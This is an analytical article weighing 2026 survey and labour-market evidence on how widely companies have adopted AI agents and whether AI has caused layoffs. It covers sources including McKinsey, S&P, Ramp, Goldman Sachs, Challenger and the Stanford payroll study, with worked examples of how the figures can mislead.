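Several other organisations published surveys of companies about AI between June and September 2026. Most of them also sell something, such as consulting, market research or software, but their interests differ from Guggenheim's. A result that several of them found is therefore unlikely to come from Guggenheim's wish to sell shares.

### Having one agent and using agents widely

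The closest figure to Guggenheim's 81% for agents comes from the market research firm IDC. Its *Agent Supplier or Featureware* (2026) reports an April survey of organisations with 500 or more employees, in which 74% had deployed at least one agent and another 15% were piloting one. IDC wrote the article to persuade software companies that their customers want to buy agents from them, and a high figure helps that argument.

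"At least one" is also an easy condition to meet, because some agents come with software that a company already uses. If the hypothetical company with 10,000 employees switches on an agent in its expenses software, and 20 people in accounts use it to check receipts, the company counts towards the 74%, even though the other 9,980 employees work as before. IDC notes that few organisations have redesigned their core processes to use AI at scale, and the Census results linked job losses to that sort of reorganisation.

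McKinsey's online survey, which ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026, asked how far companies had got with AI agents. It had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 595 of them at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of those 595, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% in 2025. Another 33% said their company was experimenting with agents or running pilots, and 27% said it used none.

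The share of these large companies using any agents rose only from 70% to 73% in a year, and most of the change came from companies that moved beyond trials. At smaller companies, the share scaling agents stayed at about 22%.

A company that is scaling agents may be doing so in only one department. Across companies of all sizes, no more than about 12% of respondents reported scaled agents in any single function. IT had the highest share, followed by knowledge management and software engineering, so the IT professionals who answered Guggenheim's questions work in the function where agents are most common.

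Two smaller surveys fall between these results. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 53% of 204 American business leaders said their organisations had deployed agents, little changed from 55% a quarter earlier, but the share coordinating several agents across workflows doubled from 9% to 18%. Battery Ventures' *State of enterprise tech spending* (2026) puts deployment at 43%, up from 33% six months before, although its summary gives 49%. Battery Ventures invests in software companies. It surveyed only 100 technology leaders, so sampling error alone could produce a ten-point rise.

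| Survey | When, in 2026 | Companies | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Guggenheim | Reported in July | Large | Agents deployed | 81% |
| IDC | April | 500 or more employees | At least one agent deployed | 74% |
| KPMG | 28 April–25 May | Revenue of $1 billion or more | Agents deployed | 53% |
| Battery Ventures | January–March | 1,000 or more employees | Agents deployed | 43% |
| McKinsey | 4 May–8 June | Revenue of $1 billion or more | Agents scaling in at least one function | 40% |

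Guggenheim's figure is the highest of the five. It is believable if it counts companies with at least one agent, but much too high if it counts only companies where agents do a large part of the work.

The New York Fed, which doesn't sell AI or shares, offers better support for the claim that adoption is surging. Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* quotes the bank as finding that more than 60% of service firms in its region used some kind of AI in 2026, up from 40% in 2025, as did about half of manufacturers, up from 26%. These firms' investments were modest, and use was mostly limited to a small share of their workers.

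McKinsey's survey gives less support to Guggenheim's figure of 19% for AI's share of IT budgets. Only 28% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations spent more than 10% of their technology budget on AI. Even if all the other organisations spent the full 10%, those above 10% would have to spend about 42% on average for the overall average to reach 19%. Large companies may spend more than the rest of McKinsey's sample, but McKinsey's result is closer to Goldman's than to Guggenheim's.

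### Expected cuts and reported cuts

In 2026 McKinsey also asked about headcount, and it could compare the answers with forecasts from its survey of June and July 2025. Both the answers and the forecasts come from people whose organisations regularly use AI.

| Effect of AI on total headcount | Expected in 2025 for the next year | Reported in 2026 for the past year | Expected in 2026 for the next year |
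|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

The number of respondents who reported a cut was less than half the number who had expected one. Increases were also rarer than expected, so respondents in 2025 seem to have overestimated how fast AI would change staffing in either direction.

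The 14% includes attrition, so it is not a layoff rate. "Little or no change" covers any change of less than 3%, so if AI led the hypothetical company to cut 250 of its 10,000 jobs, its managers would choose that answer even if the company had dismissed all 250 people.

Most of the reported cuts were fairly small. About 8% of respondents put the decrease at 3–10%, 4% put it at 11–20%, and 2% put it above 20%. The last two groups matter for the claim about mass layoffs because the hypothetical company, which loses about 800 people a year to quits and retirements, couldn't cut more than 1,000 jobs in a year by attrition alone. Some of McKinsey's respondents work at small firms, where two departures can amount to 20% of the staff, but a few large companies may well have carried out the layoffs that, according to Guggenheim's headline, had not come.

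Mostly different people answered in the two years, which weakens the comparison. If the 2026 sample included more companies with no interest in cutting staff, the forecasts would look less accurate than they were. McKinsey checked this using only the 552 people who completed both surveys and found the same pattern. This supports the comparison, though people who lost their jobs between the surveys were probably less likely to answer the second one.

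The totals also can't show whose forecasts came true. About 44% of the forecasts were right if everyone who reported a cut had expected one, but only 22% were right if half of those cuts were unexpected.

Respondents to the New York Fed's surveys, which asked specifically about layoffs, have also overestimated job losses. In 2025, 1% of service firms reported layoffs because of AI and 13% expected them in the coming months, according to *You’re much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI* (Ma, 2025). The bank warned at the time that about the same share had expected layoffs a year earlier but very few had made them, HR Dive reported. In August 2026, the New York Fed (2026) found that 4% of service firms and no manufacturers had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months.

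This is better evidence for Guggenheim's second claim than any figure in the published account of Guggenheim's survey. However, it comes from one region, and the 4% is a share of firms, not jobs. The two figures also cover different periods, since the 13% is a forecast from August 2025 onward, while the 4% result goes back only to about February 2026.

In McKinsey's newest survey, 39% of respondents expect cuts. If they overestimate by the same proportion as last time, about 17% will report cuts, which would still be more than this year's 14%. But that proportion comes from a single pair of surveys, and there is no strong reason to expect it to hold.

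The forecasters may also have been right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. An event can become more likely each year even after several predictions of it have been wrong. AI agents have improved since 2025, and many more large companies have moved them beyond trials. The New York Fed's 4% is low, but it was 1% a year earlier. Past errors are a good reason to discount the 39% forecast, but they don't show that it is wrong.

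### When "no reduction" includes fewer traditional jobs

The 73% that Elsner and colleagues gave for companies where AI had not reduced headcount or affected hiring comes from the same Battery Ventures survey. The full report from Battery Ventures breaks the answers down differently:

| Effect of AI on hiring | Share |
|---|---:|
| Shifting hiring from traditional roles to AI-focused ones | 41% |
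| Adding to existing teams without reducing headcount | 32% |
| Slowing or freezing hiring | 18% |
| No effect | 9% |

The 73% matches the sum of the first two rows. The answers that fit Elsner and colleagues' description, in the second and fourth rows, add up to only 41%. The largest group is companies that want fewer people in traditional roles. Such a company could keep its headcount steady by retraining its clerks, or by dismissing them and hiring engineers.

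None of the four answers mentions layoffs, so a company that had laid people off would have to choose the closest one. The survey also dates from the first quarter of 2026, before much of the spring's growth in agents. It gives some support to the idea that AI budgets compete with wages, since 9% of the companies funded AI entirely by moving money from headcount.

### More companies cutting than adding

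S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reported the main contrary result, a worldwide net balance of minus 5 for AI's effect on employment, down from zero a year earlier. Among large enterprises the balance was minus 8, and these firms expected minus 13 for 2026.

S&P published the report in June 2026 but collected the answers in autumn 2025, in a special round of its survey of purchasing managers. Businesses and investors use that survey to follow the economy. S&P sells data and research to investors and companies, and has no obvious reason to prefer a negative result.

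S&P's net balance of minus 5 could mean that 6% of firms cut jobs and 1% added them, or that 30% cut and 25% added. McKinsey reported both shares, with 14% of firms reporting decreases and 8% reporting increases. That gives a balance of minus 6, almost the same as S&P's. S&P's result therefore conflicts less with the other surveys than it first seems to. It looks worse mainly because a balance doesn't show how many firms reported no change, as most did in McKinsey's survey.

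The balance also varied by country, from plus 9 in Italy to minus 6 in Britain. The worldwide figure of minus 5 can't be a simple average of the figures for manufacturing (minus 7) and services (minus 6), because both are lower. A difference of one or two points is too small to support much of a conclusion.

The report's figure of 994 shrinking companies in the S&P Global 1200 comes from S&P's company database, not from the survey. It counts companies whose total headcount fell for any reason, such as weak sales or the sale of a division whose staff now work for the buyer. De Lima and colleagues judge that factors other than AI were in many cases "equally or more important".

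Only 153 of the 1,200 companies grew, which gives a net balance of about minus 70. The large enterprises in the survey reported a balance of minus 8 for AI. The two groups of companies differ, but the gap suggests that AI was not a recognised cause at most of the large companies that shrank.

De Lima and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of large-scale job displacement. In a separate S&P survey of organisations investing in AI, 24% named reducing headcount as an aim and 64% named making processes more efficient. Greater efficiency can still lead to job losses, even when an organisation doesn't name them as an aim.

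### Plans to cut where the benefit is unclear

Info-Tech's *AI Adoption & Impact Study* (2026) surveyed 551 senior leaders online between April and June, 97% of them in North America. About 28% of their organisations had adopted AI across whole departments without a clear benefit. These were the most likely to expect a net reduction in headcount, at 72%, ahead of organisations still running pilots and those with measurable benefits. If AI removed jobs by doing the work better, the organisations with the clearest benefits should have planned the most cuts.

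This fits the view of Helen Poitevin at Gartner that many chief executives use layoffs to show quick returns on AI. Another possible explanation is that companies with falling sales bought AI in a hurry, saw no benefit and cut jobs that they might have cut anyway.

But Info-Tech also found that organisations with a formal AI strategy approved by the board were unusually likely to expect job cuts, at 61%, although 60% of organisations with such a strategy had measurable benefits from AI. Even if all of the 40% without measurable benefits expected cuts, the other 21 points must come from organisations that had benefited. So at least a third of the organisations with both a strategy and measurable benefits expected job cuts.

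Info-Tech recommends that companies in this position get better at demonstrating what AI achieves, and it sells advice to IT departments that could help them do so. Its respondents were also describing cuts they expected, and the experience of McKinsey and the New York Fed suggests that many of these will not happen on time.

### Why companies that spend more on AI might hire more

*A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reports Ramp's finding that headcount grew by about 10% at companies that invested heavily in AI. Two of the researchers work at Ramp and one at Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from public online profiles. Instead of surveying companies, they matched Ramp's payment records with Revelio's employment histories for 21,559 American firms, up to February 2026.

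The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They then ranked adopters by AI spending per employee over those months and called the top third heavy adopters.

| Before adoption | Never adopted | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median headcount growth over a year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
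| Share in technology, finance and professional services | 26% | 50% | 64% |

The researchers used figures from December 2024 for firms that never adopted AI. The heavy adopters were small companies that were already growing fast, so comparing them with firms that never adopted AI would make growth that began before they adopted it look like an effect of AI.

Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with similar firms that adopted later. Suppose Firm A starts paying for AI in January 2024 and grows from 20 employees to 24 that year. Firm B, which starts paying in January 2025, grows from 20 to 22 in 2024. The method assumes that Firm A would also have added two jobs without AI, so it attributes the other two of Firm A's four new jobs to AI.

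On this basis, heavy adopters averaged 10.2% more employees over the two years after adoption than they otherwise would have had. For a firm of 27 people, that is about three jobs. The estimated gap widened to about 21% after a year. Light adopters showed no significant change.

The comparison works only if Firm A and Firm B would have grown at the same rate without AI, but firms choose when to adopt it. Suppose Firm A received $5 million from investors in December 2023. It can afford both AI tools and four new employees, while Firm B has to wait for its own investors. Firm A would have hired the same people without AI, but the method would still attribute two of those hires to AI. This is a selection problem, because the same thing that leads a firm to adopt AI also leads it to grow. The example is realistic, since venture capital funds had backed 34% of adopters and only 9.5% of the firms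 that never adopted.

The usual check is whether the two groups grew at the same rate before adoption. For heavy adopters, growth differed significantly in 3 of the 11 months tested, when chance alone would produce about one at most. The check would also miss the investment in Firm A, because the firm received the money only a month before it adopted AI.

The study's measure of heavy use may add to the bias. The measure is AI spending in the first three months divided by the number of employees before adoption. A firm that hires quickly during those months and buys AI for its new staff will appear to spend more per employee, so it is more likely to be classed as a heavy user.

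Kharazian argues that growth accelerates after adoption even among firms that had been growing at similar rates, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. The gradual increase fits firms that are learning to use AI well, but it also fits firms with new funding, which hire over many months. The best evidence for a real effect is in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. Heavy adopters there gained about 13%, and that gain passed all the checks on earlier growth. No other sector showed a significant gain.

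Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026) reports on a study by the payroll company Gusto, which found that firms with fewer than 10 employees grew by an average of 10% in the year after adopting AI, relative to comparable firms that had not adopted it. This figure is separate from Ramp's 10%. The firms mostly hired for hands-on jobs, such as cooks and therapists. Firms with 10 or more employees showed no change. Selection could explain this growth too, because a restaurant with more customers than it can serve has reasons both to try AI and to hire a cook.

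Both studies found their gains among firms far smaller than those Guggenheim surveyed. In S&P's survey, small and medium-sized firms expected AI to add jobs in 2026, with net balances of plus 3 and plus 2, while large companies expected it to cut jobs, with a net balance of minus 13. AI could therefore be helping small companies grow while large ones use it to shrink their workforces, and any layoffs should show up first in a survey of large companies.

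## What employment data showed from August to December 2026

Records of jobs, vacancies and layoffs don't depend on what managers know or are willing to admit. In the second half of 2026 they showed few layoffs across the American economy, sharp falls in employment in a handful of industries, and weak hiring of young people for work that AI can do. Much of the analysis came from Goldman Sachs, which, like Guggenheim, writes research for investors.

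### Goldman's study of exposed industries

On 19 August, Goldman's economists published *Is AI Impacting Global Labor Markets?* They compared industries by their exposure to AI, or roughly how much of the work AI could automate. Job openings had grown more slowly in more exposed industries since the second half of 2022, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026). The link was stronger in Germany, Australia and the United States than elsewhere.

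A pattern across industries can't show that AI caused the slowdown, and the timing makes that explanation harder to support. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the American job openings rate peaked at 7.5% in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hiring had the furthest to fall from that peak in industries that hired fastest during the pandemic, whether or not AI could do their work.

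Goldman's industry figures are more persuasive. Employment in call centres was 39% below its earlier trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany. Employment in software publishing, advertising services and management consulting had also dropped well below trend. Companies have been moving call centres to cheaper countries for decades, but the trend should already reflect that unless the moves sped up.

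An industry can be 39% below trend without 39% of its workers having lost their jobs. Suppose an industry had 100,000 workers in 2022 and was growing by 2% a year. On that trend it would have about 108,000 four years later, so being 39% below trend would leave it with about 66,000. That is a fall of about 10% a year, and a company with Klarna's attrition of about 20% a year could shrink that fast without dismissing anyone.

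Across the whole economy the effect was small. Goldman also analysed about 800 occupations and found that 10% more exposure to AI went with only 0.1% slower growth, according to a Chinese summary of the study, 新浪网's *高盛重磅研报：AI对总就业冲击极其有限* (2026). Goldman concluded that the effects on hiring were "clearly visible" but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", as quoted in Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026).

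### Signs outside technology companies

By late October, Goldman's list of affected industries had grown. Wilkins describes a memo, then circulating on social media, in which Goldman found AI's impact increasingly visible in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

In October, however, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, according to Irwin. But one month's figures are noisy, and openings don't always lead to hires. The US hiring rate stayed at 3.4%. Banks may also want more engineers and fewer clerks, in which case both accounts could be right.

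Goldman published more figures on 22 October, which 赵 reports in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Employment growth in the most exposed industries had run about 10,000 below its long-run trend over the previous three months, and extra hiring in AI-related construction roughly made up the difference. Among service industries, higher AI use was linked to higher unemployment at a statistically significant level, but its link to slower job growth was still not statistically significant.

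In December, Goldman found a statistically significant link between AI adoption and weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but over-hiring could still explain the link, because the technology industry adopted AI early and also hired heavily during the pandemic.

In *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (April 2026), Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had reduced job growth across the whole labour market by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. This estimate subtracts the jobs AI adds by making workers more productive and their services cheaper, so that customers buy more. By June, Goldman's estimate was a reduction of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries.

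Unlike a count of layoffs, these estimates include people whom companies never hired. But Goldman infers them from a model. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Goldman's economists thought the true effect was probably smaller, partly because the model didn't fully capture hiring to build data centres.

### Adoption at 25%

Goldman's AI Adoption Tracker of 1 December put the share of American businesses using AI at 25.0% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The figure comes from the Census Bureau's survey, which since November 2025 has covered AI use in any business function.

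The June tracker had put adoption at 19.5%, and businesses expected it to reach 22.7% within six months, according to the news aggregator puresource-news. Adoption therefore rose 5.5 points in half a year, 2.3 points more than businesses had predicted. By contrast, the McKinsey respondents of 2025 had overestimated how soon AI would reduce headcount.

The adoption figures by business size and industry are much better evidence of a surge in AI use than Guggenheim's single poll. More than half of businesses with over 250 employees expected to be using AI within six months, compared with the 37% that were using it in spring. In computing and publishing, adoption was already above 60%. Among businesses with fewer than 10 employees, adoption was growing more slowly than before.

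### Counting AI-attributed layoffs

Goldman's December tracker also counts 208,000 corporate layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 for which the company named AI as a reason. That is an average of about 5,000 a month.

American employers made 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in September 2026, according to BLS figures reported in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). The number changed little in October, according to webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026), and the layoff rate stayed at 1%, near its historic low. Goldman's figure of 5,000 a month would be about one in 320 of these job losses.

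Monthly figures varied widely around the average. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced job cuts, recorded 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May 2026, a record, but only about 8,700 from August to October combined. For October, it counted 1,265, close to Goldman's figure of about 1,200. The count rose to 20,992 in November, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

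| Period | AI-attributed cuts | As a share of 1.6 million layoffs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monthly average, May 2023–October 2026 (Goldman) | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| May 2026 (Challenger) | 38,579 | 2.4% |
| October 2026 (Challenger) | 1,265 | 0.1% |
| November 2026 (Challenger) | 20,992 | 1.3% |

On 4 December Lichtenberg wrote that the layoff count had "gone flat", citing the October figures. Challenger had published its November report the day before.

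Challenger has counted 214,218 AI-attributed job cuts since 2023, two thirds of them in 2026. Its total up to October was about 193,000, some 15,000 fewer than Goldman's. Both organisations rely on employers' announcements, so they evidently disagree about which cuts to attribute to AI.

One company may account for much of the jump in November. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and one of them, Procter & Gamble, said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, naming AI among the reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, lists 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's, a single plan accounts for most of the month's AI total. The plan also runs for years. A workforce that loses 8% of its people annually to quits and retirements, like that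 of the hypothetical company with 10,000 employees, would shrink by about 28% in four years if the company did not replace them.

Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate named AI as a factor in its own cuts. Andy Challenger noted that consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI. This fits Goldman's October memo better than the vacancy figures do, but it only shows what employers announced.

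The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI rose partly because total cuts fell. In the first 11 months of 2026, AI-attributed cuts were 160% higher than a year earlier and made up 21% of the total. Announced cuts of all kinds were 41% lower, down from 1,170,821 to 692,510. More than half of that drop came from government, where cuts fell by 92%.

### Why the counts can be too high or too low

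Layoff announcements can exaggerate the effect of AI. A company may have motives to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. If it gives AI as one of four reasons for dismissing 1,000 people, a count of AI-related layoffs may include all 1,000. A company may also announce cuts and then carry out only some of them, or find other jobs for the people affected.

The counts also miss attrition, hiring freezes and unannounced cuts. A company that replaces its support staff with AI agents can call the cuts "restructuring".

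Nobody knows the size of these errors, but the BLS total limits how large the second one can be. At ten times Goldman's average, AI would cause 50,000 layoffs a month, or about 3% of all layoffs. The national total has varied by more than that for other reasons, so tens of thousands of unreported AI layoffs a month could go unnoticed. Several hundred thousand a month would noticeably raise the total unless other layoffs fell by a similar number.

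In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, said of claims that AI was replacing workers en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data."

### Data-centre construction jobs

Goldman also credits AI with 319,000 construction jobs. That figure and the 208,000 layoffs measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not give AI's net effect on employment.

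The construction figure is an estimate of how many more people work in the kinds of construction that data centres need than if those trades had grown at the same rate as the rest of construction since 2022. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these trades employed 500,000 people in 2022 and the rest of construction has grown by 12% since. At that rate they would now employ 560,000, so if they actually employ 880,000, the estimate is 320,000 extra jobs. The method can count some workers twice, because an electrician who leaves an office project for a data centre adds one job to the data-centre trades and may also remove one from the construction jobs used for comparison.

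The layoff figure is a running total of dismissals, so it still counts someone who was laid off in 2023 and found a better job in 2024. It is therefore not the number of people now out of work because of AI, whereas the construction figure describes jobs that exist now. A proper net figure would also need to include the jobs lost to attrition and slower hiring, and the jobs AI has created outside construction.

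Even an accurate net figure would show little about who gains and who loses. A dismissed call centre worker can't easily become an electrician, and may live far from any data centre. The construction work is growing quickly for now, up from Goldman's June estimate of 212,000, but it ends when the building is finished.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI has already reduced employment comes from payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025, revised it that November and followed it with a note in March 2026. According to *AI Isn’t Coming for Your Job Yet* (Patience, 2026), their main finding was that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13–16% in relative terms since late 2022. Employment of older workers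 in the same occupations held steady.

A relative fall measures employment in one group of jobs against employment in another. Suppose 1,000 young people worked in exposed occupations in 2022 and another 1,000 in less exposed ones. If the first group shrinks to 930 while the second grows to 1,080, the exposed group is 14% smaller than if it had kept pace, although it lost only 70 jobs. If the exposed group lost no jobs and the other grew to about 1,160, the relative fall would also be 14%.

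The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work rather than mainly assisting the worker, as one would expect if AI were the cause. Goldman's August study also found the strongest effects among entry-level employees, and its December tracker showed unemployment among young technology workers rising above the rate for all technology workers.

British vacancies show a similar pattern. Patience cites a government assessment in which job adverts fell by 38% in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21% in those with low exposure. Most of the 21% fall must be due to something other than AI, which presumably accounts for a similar part of the 38% fall. AI is a plausible cause of the 17-point difference.

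### Interest rates and over-hiring

Critics of the Stanford study argue that a hiring freeze could explain the contrast between age groups without any AI. In their account, employers stopped recruiting because interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. A freeze mostly hurts people who don't yet have a job, so young workers would suffer while older colleagues kept their jobs.

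Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates don't explain why the fall was so much larger for beginners in exposed occupations. Their estimates account for shocks that affect a whole employer. If high interest rates make a bank hire fewer people of every kind, it should have fewer young programmers and fewer young branch staff, and the difference between the two groups shouldn't change much. The result also holds when they exclude jobs that people can do remotely, which weakens the theory that remote work has made beginners harder to train and so less attractive to hire.

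Over-hiring is harder to rule out. A company that recruited too many junior programmers in 2021 would later want fewer of them, and controlling for company-wide shocks wouldn't remove that effect. The fall in call centre employment in three countries suggests that over-hiring in software isn't the only cause. Still, nobody can say with much confidence how much each cause contributed to the shortfall in programming jobs.

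The Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations was changing no faster than when personal computers or the internet arrived, and that an occupation's exposure to AI was unrelated to its employment. Both this and the Stanford result could be true, even though they seem to conflict, because an occupation's total employment can hide a fall among beginners. If people aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation and their number drops by 15%, total employment drops by only 1.5%, which hiring a few more experienced people would offset.

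Patience mostly agrees with Yale on the economy as a whole and with Stanford on entry-level jobs, which seems about right. European evidence is more positive. In a European Central Bank survey of some 5,000 firms, those that used AI intensively were about 4% more likely to be adding staff, though the minority that used it mainly to cut costs hired less. The link between AI use and hiring may exist because growing firms have more money to spend on AI, as with Ramp's customers.

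### How beginners can disappear without layoffs

There can be a shortage of beginners even if every company surveyed truthfully reports no layoffs. Suppose the hypothetical company with 10,000 employees has 1,000 aged 22 to 25, with 250 at each age. Every year the 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the age group, and the company hires 250 new 22-year-olds. For simplicity, assume nobody in this age group quits.

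Then AI takes over some of the work that beginners used to do, and the company hires 200 a year instead of 250.

| Age | Employees before | Employees three years later |
|---|---:|---:|
| 22 | 250 | 200 |
| 23 | 250 | 200 |
| 24 | 250 | 200 |
| 25 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 |

The company has 15% fewer young employees, a drop within the range of the Stanford estimate, but it hasn't dismissed anyone. Its total headcount has fallen by 150, or 1.5%, in three years. Its managers would have to answer "little or no change" in McKinsey's survey, and Challenger would have no layoffs to count. An IT professional at the company who answered Guggenheim's questions might not have noticed the decline.

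In the fourth year, the last full-sized group of recruits turns 26 and the number of young employees settles at 800. It would fall further only if the company cut recruitment again. So if payroll data stopped getting worse in 2027, that wouldn't mean the company had gone back to hiring beginners as it used to.

Many companies say they intend to do something like this. In a series of surveys by Enterprise Technology Research, which belongs to the same group as Patience's employer, the share agreeing that AI would slow their hiring rose from about 31% to 47%, while the share expecting it to lead to headcount cuts rose from about 26% to 32%. Such surveys have predicted the timing of cuts poorly, but companies can slow hiring more easily than they can cut staff, and the payroll data suggest that they had begun to do so.

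People who already have jobs are safer, but that advantage ends if they lose them. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over were affected most, with the search for a new job lasting about five weeks longer.

### Layoffs, morale and productivity

Companies that dismiss people because of AI may get less from the technology. Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues studied American public companies over five years, using hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs, thousands of financial reports and millions of Glassdoor employee reviews. Ma described the research in an article that Fortune republished in August 2026.

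They found that announcements of AI-related job cuts and AI investment rose together. Some companies cut staff before investing, to free up money. Ma argues that the link is unlikely to be a coincidence, because managers who have spent heavily on AI need to show a return quickly. This explanation is reasonable and agrees with that of Helen Poitevin at Gartner. But companies talked about AI much more in 2026 than in 2021, so both kinds of announcement would probably have risen even if the companies cutting jobs were not the ones investing.

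The average share price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero. Block's shares jumped, but in more than half the cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. A company that blames AI for layoffs to please investors therefore can't count on a higher share price.

Comments about AI in the Glassdoor reviews were much more negative than reviews in general, and the harshest were about job security. Employees' attitudes towards AI worsened sharply after their company announced AI-related layoffs. Companies where employees felt better about AI were also more productive, judging by their financial results.

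Ma concludes that such layoffs undermine the productivity gains they are supposed to deliver. This could well be true, since workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI have little reason to help it succeed. The evidence that morale drops after an announcement is fairly convincing, because the reviews come from before and after the same event. The evidence linking morale to productivity is weaker. It shows only an association, and the causation could run the other way. A struggling company is likely to have unhappy staff, low productivity and layoffs at the same time.

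If Ma is right, companies have a reason to prefer attrition to layoffs, because it saves on wages without frightening the people who have to use the AI. That would keep layoffs low even at companies that need fewer workers.

### Goldman's warning about a recession

The layoff figures were low while the economy was growing, but Goldman doubts they would stay low in a recession. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimated in the note of 22 October that AI could displace up to 9% of workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%.

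Both estimates are based on the effects of earlier technologies. Zhao reports that each 1% rise in productivity from new technology has historically increased the cumulative rate at which people left or lost their jobs by up to 0.6 percentage points and lowered the hiring rate by about 0.2 points. Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, which would increase the rate of job losses and departures by up to 9 points and lower the hiring rate by about 3. The estimates depend heavily on the 15% forecast and on AI affecting jobs as earlier technologies did.

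In June Briggs had estimated that the 9% would amount to about 15 million workers over a decade. Spread evenly, that is 125,000 a month, or about 8% of current layoffs, but Briggs doesn't expect an even spread. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered to its earlier level. Companies seem to put off automating people's jobs until falling sales force them to cut costs.

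Goldman also examined 25 occupations that technology had hit especially hard, including typists, travel agents and film processors. Their employment fell by an average of 25% in five years, and by an extra 4% for every point rise in the national unemployment rate. In 19 of the 25, people left or lost their jobs at a higher rate than before, by 3.8 percentage points a year on average. Hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points.

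This history fits poorly with 2026, when hiring of beginners was weak and layoffs were rare. AI may work differently from earlier technologies, perhaps because it is better at a beginner's tasks than at an experienced worker's. If it does not, much of the hiring slowdown has causes other than AI, and most of the displacement is still to come.

American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the BLS revised the figures for September and October down by a combined 78,000. A fall of 6,000 is too small to distinguish from no change, and one bad month doesn't establish a recession. But a downturn may not be far off, and it would be the first test of Briggs's theory. Briggs would expect companies that have so far left vacancies unfilled to start dismissing people.
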